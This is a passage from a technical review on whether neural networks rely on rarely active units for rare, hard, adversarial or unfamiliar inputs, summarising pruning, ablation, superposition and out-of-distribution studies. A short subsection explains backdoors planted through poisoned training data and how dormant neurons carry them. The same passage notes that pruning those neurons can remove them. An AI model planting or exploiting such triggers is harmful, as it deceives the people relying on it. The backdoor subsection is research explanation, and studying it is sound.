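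A list of affected images can also mix unusual examples, which a network could learn, with mislabelled ones, which it shouldn't. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) found that networks ended up with similarly low confidence on both kinds. Adding altered copies of the images to the training data raised confidence on the unusual images but mostly left it low on the mislabelled ones.

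### Rare diseases in medical images

*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether pruning harms rare classes first, regardless of which weights it removes. The researchers pruned two kinds of image network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. The X-ray training set has 44,625 images with no disease and only 88 with pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest). The researchers removed up to 95% of the weights by four methods. One removed the smallest weights, two used gradients to estimate which weights mattered, and one removed weights at random.

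Under all four methods, rarer diseases generally lost a fifth of their score sooner than common ones. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network represents common diseases redundantly and relies on fewer pathways for rare ones. This hypothesis doesn't require rare diseases to have units of their own, since those few pathways could also serve common diseases. The random method is the most informative here because it removes weights regardless of how much the network uses them. Rare diseases still failed first under this method, as they would if they were merely more fragile.

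The scoring may exaggerate the pattern. Khalid and colleagues used average precision, which measures how well a network ranks images with a given label above images without it. A random ranking scores roughly the share of images that have the label, which is 0.38 for "no finding" in the X-ray test set and 0.0026 for calcification of the aorta. A score of 0.6 for "no finding" can therefore fall by only about 37% before the ranking is random, while a score of 0.1 for calcification of the aorta can fall by 97%. Comparing relative losses makes the rare class look more vulnerable even if the network has lost all ability to recognise either class.

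### Hard problems for pruned language models

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argued that the smallest weights in language models, which engineers usually remove first, hold knowledge that difficult tasks need. They made tasks harder in several ways, such as offering four answers instead of two or giving the model fewer worked examples. The harder the task, the more performance fell as they removed small weights.

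Harder tasks probably also have smaller margins, so this is again half of a dissociation. But Yin and colleagues didn't find the same steady relationship between difficulty and harm when they disturbed the network by storing its weights less precisely. This is some evidence that margins alone don't explain the result.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, came closer to a fair comparison by starting with 28 programming problems that the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had solved in every sampled attempt. They split the problems into two equal groups by the length of the model's original answers. After they removed 30% of the channels in its feed-forward layers, the model solved the problems with shorter answers 65.0% of the time and those with longer answers 29.9% of the time.

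A network can get two kinds of input right every time and still be closer to failing on one of them, though, and a longer answer has more steps that can go wrong. If the damage made every step equally likely to fail, having 2.8 times as many steps would explain the whole difference (0.65^2.8 ≈ 0.30).

The same work includes a direct test of removing little-used parts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. With 2,048 attempts at each problem, the full model solved 29 of the 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. When Song and Zheng kept only the half of the experts that the router used most often, the model solved the same 29. The reduced model also needed fewer attempts per problem to solve 87% of the 30 problems, 14 compared with 20 for the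 full model.

This is good evidence that the least-used experts weren't essential for hard mathematics. It doesn't rule out small dedicated units, because each expert contains many neurons, and the remaining experts may include neurons that are important but rarely active. Competition problems are also difficult without being ambiguous.

A general fault can look like the loss of a special ability. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues pruned a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, then tested it on mathematics problems it had solved before pruning. When they removed 60% of its weights instead of 50%, the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share that finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

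At 60% pruning, about 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically in about the first eighth of the text, but the model then repeated itself instead of stopping. Problems that take longer to solve give a model more chances to start looping, so pruning could hurt performance most on hard problems even if it damaged only the model's ability to stop.

Difficulty doesn't always predict which tasks fail first. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) reports that in one of three datasets, heavy pruning generally reduced models' accuracy more on simple and medium requests than on complex ones. This resembles the missing half of the dissociation, in which pruning harms easy cases more than hard ones, but the models may simply have had less accuracy to lose on complex requests.

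### Units that respond to one class

Pruning removes thousands of weights at once, so it says little about single units. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed neurons and channels from image classifiers and asked whether the most selective ones mattered most. They measured class selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is a unit's average activation on its favourite class and r is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

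Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than the rest. On handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. They also found that networks trained on random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels as units were removed. This is consistent with memorised exceptions taking up extra units, but also with memorised examples having small margins.

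Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't show what a selective channel does. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A 23-point loss in one class changes the average over 365 classes by just 0.06 points.

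A channel's selectivity predicted the largest loss that removing it caused in any one class. Removing the ten channels that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing random channels had almost no effect.

The bed and waterfall channels come close to a double dissociation, since each matters most to its own group of places. But the dissociation is between kinds of places, not between hard and easy cases. A bed detector is an ordinary feature of the kind the third view relies on, and it presumably responds to clear bedrooms as well as confusing ones.

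Networks don't need much class selectivity either. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, penalised it in the training loss. This raised one network's accuracy by over 2%. In another, they cut average selectivity by 60% with no loss of accuracy, and almost to zero with a loss of about 2%.

These results are evidence against the idea that a classifier needs a separate unit for each class, but they are weaker evidence about whether it has units for hard cases. A unit that signaled uncertainty equally for every class would have a class selectivity of zero, so the penalty wouldn't discourage it.

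### Weights that few examples use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to isolating little-used parts. It separates directions in the weights that serve memorised text from directions that many inputs share. A change to the weights that ruins one memorised passage usually has no effect on other text. Directions that only a few examples depend on therefore look flat on average, even though the loss curves sharply along them for those examples. For instance, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest averages 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example averages 1.

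Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix into simple components. Each component reads one pattern of incoming activations and writes one pattern of output, and its average curvature is approximately

(strength of the input pattern) × (strength of the gradients on the output pattern),

with both strengths measured as average squares over a sample of training text. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and removed the rest. They did this to two of the weight matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model.

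| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the heads of companies, one of the least frequent relations in the test, but hardly changed on countries' largest cities. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model produced exactly the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260.

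This supports part of the first view, because some weights serve a narrow range of inputs and the model can lose them while keeping much of its general ability. But the harm seems to depend more on how narrowly the model uses a weight than on how hard the input is. Performance held up on difficult logic puzzles but not on simple sums, which are neither ambiguous nor especially rare. The components are also spread across many neurons, so the result doesn't identify dedicated units.

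Recitation may have dropped partly because a single wrong token counts as a failure. The model had to get 48 tokens in a row right to recite a passage from the training text, and the last eight tokens right to complete a historical quotation. A model with a 95% chance of getting each token right would recite about 9% of the passages and complete 66% of the quotations. The edited model recited about 3% of the passages and completed 16% of the quotations, so the loss on quotations is too large to be explained by a 5% chance of error on each token. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

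An experiment on images is harder to explain this way. Merullo and colleagues trained a classifier with random labels on 10% of its images, then removed the low-curvature components from two layers. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label to 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so the edit did more than add noise. As with example-tied dropout, the exceptions could be separated from the general rule, but here the researchers hadn't assigned them a place in the network in advance.

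Merullo and colleagues didn't find the reverse case, weights whose removal destroys logical reasoning but leaves recitation intact. Such weights may not exist, because reciting a passage also depends on what the model uses to read and write any text.

### Planted triggers in dormant neurons

Planted triggers, also called backdoors, show that little-used units can produce a rare behaviour. Someone who controls part of the training data can teach a network to behave normally until a chosen signal appears, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, and then give a chosen answer. In some of these networks, the neurons that produce this behaviour are almost inactive on ordinary inputs. Removing them can disable the trigger with little effect on anything else.

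Such neurons are selective, rarely active and causally important, so they fit all three parts of the claim about dedicated units. But a planted trigger is designed to be distinctive and is always paired with the same answer, so a network can easily learn it as a separate rule. A naturally ambiguous image has no such mark, and most of what it contains also appears in easy images. Planted behaviour can also involve neurons that are active on ordinary inputs, so a search of dormant neurons won't always find it.

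## What adversarial examples show about rarely used units

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. In most experiments, the input is a small photograph, and the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person hardly notices. Attackers usually find the change by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and cuts the total change back to the permitted limit after each one.

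Adversarial attacks are a useful test for dedicated units because researchers can use them to move clear inputs across a decision boundary. An attack might work through units dedicated to close cases, units with no role on normal inputs, or small shifts in ordinary features.

An attacker can fool a network that has a unit for close cases without activating that unit. In the toy classifier, the robin has 0.9 of evidence for wings and 0.1 for fur, and scores +0.8. If an attacker lowers the wing evidence and raises the fur evidence, each by just over 0.4, the score falls below zero. The total evidence is still 1.0, and the conflict unit activates only above 1.5, so it stays at zero throughout. An inactive ReLU unit also has a gradient of zero, so an attacker who follows gradients has no reason to use it.

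### Channels that attacked images switch on

The main evidence that attacks increase activity in rarely used units comes from two studies of image classifiers. Bai and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (2021), found that attacked images activate a network's channels more evenly than normal images do. Yan, Zhang and colleagues, in *CIFS* (2021), examined which channels attacks activate. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier whose last hidden layer has 512 channels, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The network averages each channel over the whole image and computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these averages, so a channel's weight for "airplane" determines whether its activity raises or lowers the airplane score.

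For each class, Yan and colleagues recorded each channel's average activation and how often it was active. They counted a channel as active on an image if its activation exceeded 1% of the largest activation of any channel. Normal images strongly and frequently activated the channels that count as evidence for their class. Attacked images, all of which the network misclassified, tended to raise the activation of channels that count as evidence against their class.

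Part of this result follows from the definition of an attack. The channels' activations can't be negative, so the score of the right class can fall only if channels with positive weights become less active or channels with negative weights become more active.

Yan and colleagues plotted the frequencies one class at a time, as did *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022), which uses the same 1% threshold. This makes the frequencies less informative, because a channel that is inactive on airplanes may respond to ships. If it is active on every ship and nothing else, its frequency is zero for airplanes but 10% over the whole dataset. An attack that makes the network label an airplane "ship" would then activate a channel that looks unused but normally responds to ships. Finding channels with no role on normal inputs would require counting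 over all ten classes.

Adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images, reduced the mismatch between normal and attacked images. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 0% to 46.6%, though it was 69.0% for cars and 16.7% for cats. Attacked images still over-activated around 150 channels that count against the right class. After this training, roughly 200 channels that count against "airplane" were each active on more than 40% of airplane images, so they were not rarely used.

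### Defences that turn channels down

If attacks depended on channels with no useful role, turning those channels down should stop the attacks. Bai and colleagues built a defence on this idea. A small extra classifier inside the network makes an early prediction, and the network rescales its channels by their importance to that prediction. Yan and colleagues used a similar design but judged importance by the two most likely classes. This raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 46.6% to 51.2%.

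They also tested the defence of Bai and colleagues against attacks aimed at different parts of the network. When a 100-step attack aimed only at the final answer, accuracy on the attacked images was 88.2%, higher than the 86.7% on normal images. An attack that improves accuracy has failed to find a harmful direction, though one may still exist. When the attack aimed at one of the extra classifiers instead, accuracy fell to 43.2%, below the 44.7% of an adversarially trained network without the defence. Such reversals are common. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks tailored to each.

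Yan and colleagues' defence did no better in a later comparison. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks in which an image counts only if the network withstands every attack on it. They used three datasets, two networks and three kinds of adversarial training. In all 18 combinations, both defences scored 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points below adversarial training alone. Yan and colleagues had reported a gain under AutoAttack, but they used only two of its attacks and 2,000 images. Gonçalves and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, although they ran the official code for the older ones.

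When a defence that suppresses certain channels fails, the failure suggests that attacks don't depend on any special group of channels. The suppressed channels may still have played a part in the original attack, because an attacker who knows about the defence can switch to others.

An ablation by Gonçalves and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their method sorts the channels of one layer into two groups for each image. Switching off one group cut accuracy on normal images from 85.1% to 32.4%, while switching off the other left it at 85.0%, so the network hardly needed the second group for normal images. Switching off the second group also left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged, at 46.6% compared with 46.7% when all the channels were active. If attacks relied on units with no normal role, removing those units should have raised accuracy under attack.

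*Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) argues that the activations other defences suppress still contain useful evidence. Kim, Cho and colleagues trained a small additional network to adjust these activations to support the right class. In the comparison by Gonçalves and colleagues, this did better than adversarial training alone in 14 of the 18 combinations, mostly by less than one percentage point. Some of the gain may come from the additional network's extra weights. Still, the gain is easier to explain if the attack distorts ordinary features than if it acts on units that have no other function.

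### How small overlaps add up

Superposition could explain how an attacker pushes ordinary features far enough to change the answer. A network can normally suppress the interference between overlapping features by ignoring any activation below a threshold. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, develop an argument from Elhage and colleagues about how an attacker gets past the threshold. Suppose the attacker wants to activate a target feature. If feature i overlaps the target by εᵢ and the attacker changes its activation by δᵢ, the target receives

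δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + δ₃ε₃ + …

For example, suppose 400 features each overlap the target by 0.05, half positively and half negatively, and the target activates only when its input exceeds 0.5. On a normal input, perhaps ten of the features are active with strength 1. Even if all ten overlaps are positive, the interference is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, which isn't enough to activate the target. An attacker can change all 400 features by only 0.03, raising those with positive overlaps and lowering those with negative ones. The target then receives 400 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.6 and activates. Changes of the same size in random directions would typically add up to only about 0.03, because most would cancel.

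An attack of this kind could easily activate a rare feature, since networks tend to store rare features in shared space. An experimenter who compared normal and attacked images would then find a rarely active feature that causes the wrong answer. But the feature would rarely be active because its subject is rare, and it might have nothing to do with ambiguous or confusable inputs.

Gorton and Lewis tested the argument in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how often features were active in the data, which changes how many features a network stores per dimension. They then attacked each network with a change one tenth the size of the input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where networks stored features in opposite pairs.

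Changing how often features are active also changes the inputs, so a useful check is to do the reverse and train networks adversarially on the same data. This led the networks to store fewer features per dimension. In one pair that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average overlap was half as large in the adversarially trained network.

Superposition is hard to measure in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a stand-in. They compared versions of ResNet-18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to withstand attacks of different sizes. With the same number of active latents, autoencoders copied the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and say they have no alternative explanation. However, the robust networks' activations might vary along fewer dimensions, which would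 make them easier to copy even if the features overlapped just as much within those dimensions.

They also counted the active latents for 100,000 images of each kind. The table gives the average per image at successive stages of the network.

| Stage | Normal images | One-step attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Block 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Block 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
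| Block 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Block 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last block, PGD increased the number of active latents 2.8-fold. That looks more like a broad increase in active features than a few special units for confusable inputs. But the one-step attack hardly changed the number there, and one-step attacks can also produce wrong answers, so crossing a decision boundary may not require many extra latents. An autoencoder trained on normal images may also use more latents on any unfamiliar activations. Random noise of the same size as the attack would be a good control for this. Gorton and Lewis don't report how often the extra latents are active on normal images, so these latents could be rare features, common ones or both.

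### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated which attack should work best and compared it with the attacks that PGD found. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network has to compress this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. Let w_c be the direction in which it stores class c. To move an input from class s to class t, the attacker should change the evidence for each class c in proportion to

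w_c · (w_t − w_s).

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify a truck as a car, and the ship direction overlaps the car direction by 0.3 and the truck direction by −0.1. The difference, 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, is positive, so the attacker should add some evidence for ships, even though ships are irrelevant to the choice between a truck and a car.

PGD, which doesn't use this formula, found almost the same changes. Their cosine similarity to the predicted ones was between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with zero for random changes. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. (They recalculated the right answer after every change, so an attack that really made another class the strongest didn't count.)

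The overlaps also determined whether an attack on one network worked on another. Attacks transferred 98% of the time when the training data forced networks to arrange the classes in the same way, and 5% of the time when it didn't.

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They then checked whether an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target matched the overlaps. In one example, an attack that changed "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The average correlation between the side effects and the overlaps was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

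Some of this difference would probably appear even if attacks did not depend on the overlaps. In two dimensions, any movement from one class towards another has to point in roughly the predicted direction, while in ten dimensions it can deviate far more. The two-dimensional network was also only 58.7% accurate on normal images, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the effective number of dimensions in the activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

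Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but they say they haven't shown that it is necessary. The ResNet-18 in the channel study is a reason for caution, because attacks reduced its accuracy to 0% even though its 512 channels gave it ample room to keep ten classes apart. Overlapping features in earlier layers may have been responsible, but experiments on the class directions don't test that.

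### Patterns that are useful but fragile

The main rival explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019), which argues that images contain many faint patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and an attacker can fool it by reversing them.

A network doesn't need superposition to be vulnerable in this way. Suppose a classifier with one output and no superposition adds up 1,000 pixels, each of which averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The sign of a single pixel is right only 54% of the time. The sum averages 100 for cats with a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker lowers every pixel by 0.2, the average sum for cats becomes −100 and the classifier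 gets cats wrong 99.9% of the time.

Both explanations depend on many small changes adding up. The attacker changes real evidence for the wrong class in one explanation, and unrelated features with overlapping directions in the other.

To support their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, relabelled each image with the wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified unaltered images far better than chance. This could only happen if the alterations contained patterns that also occur in real members of the wrong class.

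Gorton and Lewis reply that interference can explain this too, because the alterations contain combinations of useful features. Stevinson and colleagues' formula makes the reply plausible. A class direction overlaps completely with itself, so the attacker usually adds the most evidence for the target class, and a new network could learn from that evidence. Stevinson and colleagues also found that image networks with different random starting points arranged their classes in similar ways (their overlaps had correlations of at least 0.8), so even the side effects might be informative for a second network. The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that attacks contain something useful, but it doesn't settle whether the fragility comes from the images or from how networks store them.

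Later work suggests that the fragile patterns are useful mainly for classification. Li and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that these patterns were much less useful to networks trained without labels, for instance to fill in hidden parts of images.

Under either explanation, the features that move an input across the decision boundary are also used on normal inputs. Both explanations therefore favour the third view, that networks decide close cases through ordinary features acting together.

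### Plateaus around real activations

Language models are quite tolerant of small disturbances, which would be surprising if small errors could easily add up in this way. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, in *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* (2024), gradually changed the hidden state for one prompt into the hidden state for another. The model's output hardly changed at first, then changed sharply over a short distance. Real activations therefore seem to sit on plateaus, where small changes have little effect. The plateaus became more distinct during training and in larger models.

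The threshold in the interference example produces a small plateau of this kind. The target feature stays at zero until the interference passes 0.5, so random errors don't affect it, but an attacker can push it past that threshold by coordinating the changes. Networks can therefore tolerate noise yet be vulnerable to attack.

The sharp change between plateaus also fits Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's prediction that networks are most sensitive near a boundary. But it doesn't show which units produce the change. They could be ordinary features that pass their thresholds together, or units that are active only between plateaus. Because of the plateaus, a weak push in a steering experiment may have no effect even along a direction that the model uses.

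### Close to a boundary but clear to a person

When an attack alters a photograph of a cat so that a network labels it "dog", the photograph still looks like a cat to a person. It isn't ambiguous, because it has one reasonable label, and it needn't resemble a dog. It is close to a decision boundary only in the sense that a small change to the pixels restores the right label.

Inside the network, an adversarial image may be close to the boundary between classes or far from it. An attack that stops as soon as the answer changes leaves the image near the boundary, but PGD can keep raising the loss and push the hidden state deep into the wrong class. Yan and colleagues' adversarially trained network ranked the right class first for 46.6% of attacked images and in the top two for 71.7%, so the right class came second in nearly half of its errors.

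If a few general units respond to the network's uncertainty, they might be active on an image that has barely crossed the decision boundary but not on one that the network confidently misclassifies. An attack that maximises the loss also tends to suppress these units, because their activity would lower confidence in the wrong answer and so reduce the loss. A unit's inactivity on attacked images is therefore poor evidence that it does nothing on naturally hard ones.

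## Do rarely active units govern behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

A network learns what a unit should do only from inputs that activate it. When a ReLU neuron is inactive, the gradients on its incoming and outgoing weights are zero. If a neuron is active on one normal input in a million, the other 999,999 contribute nothing to the gradient on its weights. An unfamiliar input could activate many such neurons at once, with unpredictable effects on the answer. On this argument, rarely active units matter because they have received little training, not because training built them for hard cases, as the first view holds.

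Training often includes weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, a weight that gets no gradient shrinks to 37% of its starting value over 100,000 steps. Rarely active units therefore become weaker but don't disappear.

In the toy classifier, which weighs evidence from wings (*a*) against evidence from fur (*b*), an unfamiliar input can activate the conflict unit more strongly than the bat does or leave it inactive. The unit is active when *a* + *b* exceeds 1.5. A fur coat with costume wings might give *a* = *b* = 0.95, which raises the unit to 0.4, twice its value for the bat. The score then falls to −0.6, and the classifier gives "mammal" a higher probability than it does for the bat. A bicycle might give *a* = *b* = 0.05, which leaves the unit inactive. The score is then zero, and the classifier gives both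 classes equal probability.

### Familiar features that stay quiet

An image classifier's highest class score tends to be low for objects from unknown classes, which gives a simple way to spot them. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that this works mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than because the network detects something new.

In one experiment, a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes was tested on all ten. In the last hidden layer, an image from a known class produced about 10 activations above 1 on average, and an image from an unknown class produced about 6. Unknown classes produced fewer activations at every threshold except the very lowest. Unknown classes could therefore produce extra faint activations, but these add little to the class scores.

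To find out which features were missing, Dietterich and Guyer trained another network on eight kinds of object, such as dogs and trains, and held out seven others, such as cats and buses. To identify the features that depended on the object, they blurred the object in each photograph of a known class and left the background sharp. They then compared 857 photographs of unknown objects with typical photographs of the predicted class, and calculated how much each type of feature lowered the highest class score. Features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class explained nearly all the variation between photographs. In the photograph with the lowest score, they accounted for 6.2 of a total shortfall of 7.5.

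Class scores are weighted sums of the last layer's activations, so the missing activity lowers them. This explains why the network is less confident, but not why one wrong class beats another or what happened in earlier layers.

The hypothesis predicts that the highest class score will distinguish unknown objects from known ones better than the Mahalanobis distance, which uses all features to measure how far an image's activations lie from the average for each class. When Dietterich and Guyer tested both on CIFAR-10, the class score reached an AUROC of 0.88 and the distance reached 0.60.

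Later results suggest that this depends on the architecture. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested both methods on eight sets of unfamiliar images. The class score again did better with ResNet-50, a convolutional network (0.87 against 0.74), but the distance did better with a vision transformer (0.89 against 0.75). A distance can register unusual activity as well as missing activity, so missing features may matter less in transformers.

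Dietterich and Guyer also tested the effect of more specialised features by training one network on ten classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more. They counted a feature as active when it exceeded the 60th percentile of all activations. In the first network, every feature was active on at least 20% of test images from the ten classes. In the second, 5 of the 384 features were active on at most 2% of those images. Images from unknown classes still produced fewer strong activations in the second network than images from known classes, so they didn't cause widespread activity in its rarer features. The five rarest features probably responded to the 80 added classes, which the test images left out, so they may not have been rarely active over the whole training set.

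A network may be unable to represent features it has never needed. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment on kittens raised seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. A kitten raised with vertical lines would play with an upright rod but ignore a horizontal one. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) concludes that detectors based only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network represents poorly. Such detectors can also miss an unknown object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all its usual features.

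### Falling back on a constant guess

If familiar features stay inactive, something else has to determine the output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that outputs tend to move towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the single output that would have the lowest average loss on the training data if it were given for every input. For an ordinary classifier, that output gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

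Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text with three loss functions. They measured unfamiliarity by how confidently a simple classifier could tell the test inputs from the training inputs. The more confident the classifier was, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant guess. One of the text results may be partly due to how the data were selected, because the unfamiliar product reviews included only those that the network had misclassified. A network is probably less confident about such reviews even when they are familiar.

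Networks tend to fall back on a constant guess for unfamiliar inputs because, after training, each layer's weights respond mostly to a few directions that training inputs occupy. Unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer, while the constants that each layer adds stay the same size. Kang and colleagues calculated what the output would be if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the constant guess. This is causal evidence about where the guess comes from, but the calculation removed the whole signal, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rarely active units.

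They also studied a simplified network with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and one constant added at the end. They proved that training makes this constant proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples with the smallest margin, which are those nearest the boundary between the classes. If 30 of these examples are labelled +1 and 10 are labelled −1, the network's default output leans towards +1. These examples therefore influence the network's answers even on inputs far from its training data.

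Such a default can lead a network to abstain without any special unit for uncertainty. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction gives abstaining the highest reward. The network abstained more often as the researchers added noise to its images.

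The pattern has exceptions. Adversarial images of digits produced larger activations than normal images did, and outputs further from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages moved towards its default when the photographs were blurry, but gave higher ages when they contained speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, in which case the error came from a feature that the network uses all the time.

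The results are also averages over whole datasets, so a network can still give confident wrong answers on individual inputs, such as labelling the liver scan "airplane".

### More latents for misspelt text

The main evidence that unfamiliar inputs increase activity comes from language models. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on simple stories written by another language model. The stories should contain no typos, so misspelt words were unfamiliar to the model. Because every character was a separate token, a typo couldn't change how the text was divided.

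Suresh and colleagues then added typos to 50 new stories. In each chosen word they swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one nearby on the keyboard or changed the capitalisation. They counted how many different latents of a sparse autoencoder were active anywhere in each story. The count rose almost in proportion to the share of words with typos. When every word had a typo, the model's sixth layer had nearly 30% more active latents than with clean text.

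Typos also reduced the accuracy of larger models on MMLU exam questions. With typos in 5% of words, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, GPT-4o mini from 82.1% to 74.9% and GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. As typos increased, more latents again became active in an autoencoder for Llama. Suresh and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar text leads models to activate spurious concepts, which may interfere with their performance.

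To measure how unusual an input is, they combine two signs of unfamiliarity in an energy score:

‖x − x̂‖²/s + the sum over all latents of zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

The first part is the squared error of the autoencoder's copy x̂, divided by s, the median error on the autoencoder's training text. In the second part, zᵢ is the activation of latent i, and pᵢ is how frequently that latent activates on the training text. The logarithm is about 2.2 for a latent with a frequency of 0.1 and 9.2 for one with a frequency of 0.0001, so the rarer latent adds about four times as much to the score when their activations are equal.

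A high score doesn't necessarily mean that rare latents are active. Raising the more common latent's activation from 1 to 5.2 increases the score as much as raising the rarer one's from 0 to 1. A less accurate copy also increases the score. In the small GPT-2, the average score rose from 528 for clean stories to 569 for the same stories with typos in half the words, but the total alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from rare latents.

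The energy score distinguishes clean stories from misspelt ones. With typos in 20% of words, it reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.57 for the entropy of the model's predictions. With typos in 80% of words, it was almost perfect.

The energy score also helped choose useful training examples. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelt stories into ten equal groups by energy score and fine-tuned a separate copy of the small GPT-2 on each group. They left the misspelt characters out of the loss so that the model would learn to process typos without learning to produce them. On new misspelt stories, models trained on the three highest-scoring groups ended with a loss about 3% lower than the model trained on the lowest-scoring group. The model trained on the highest-scoring group reached the lowest-scoring group's final loss in two thirds as many steps.

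The score therefore reflects something that affects the language model as well as the autoencoder. High-scoring stories might contain typos that are harder to read, which would give the model more to learn. But fine-tuning changed the weights throughout the model, so the result doesn't show that rarely active units caused the original errors.

### A poor fit in the autoencoder

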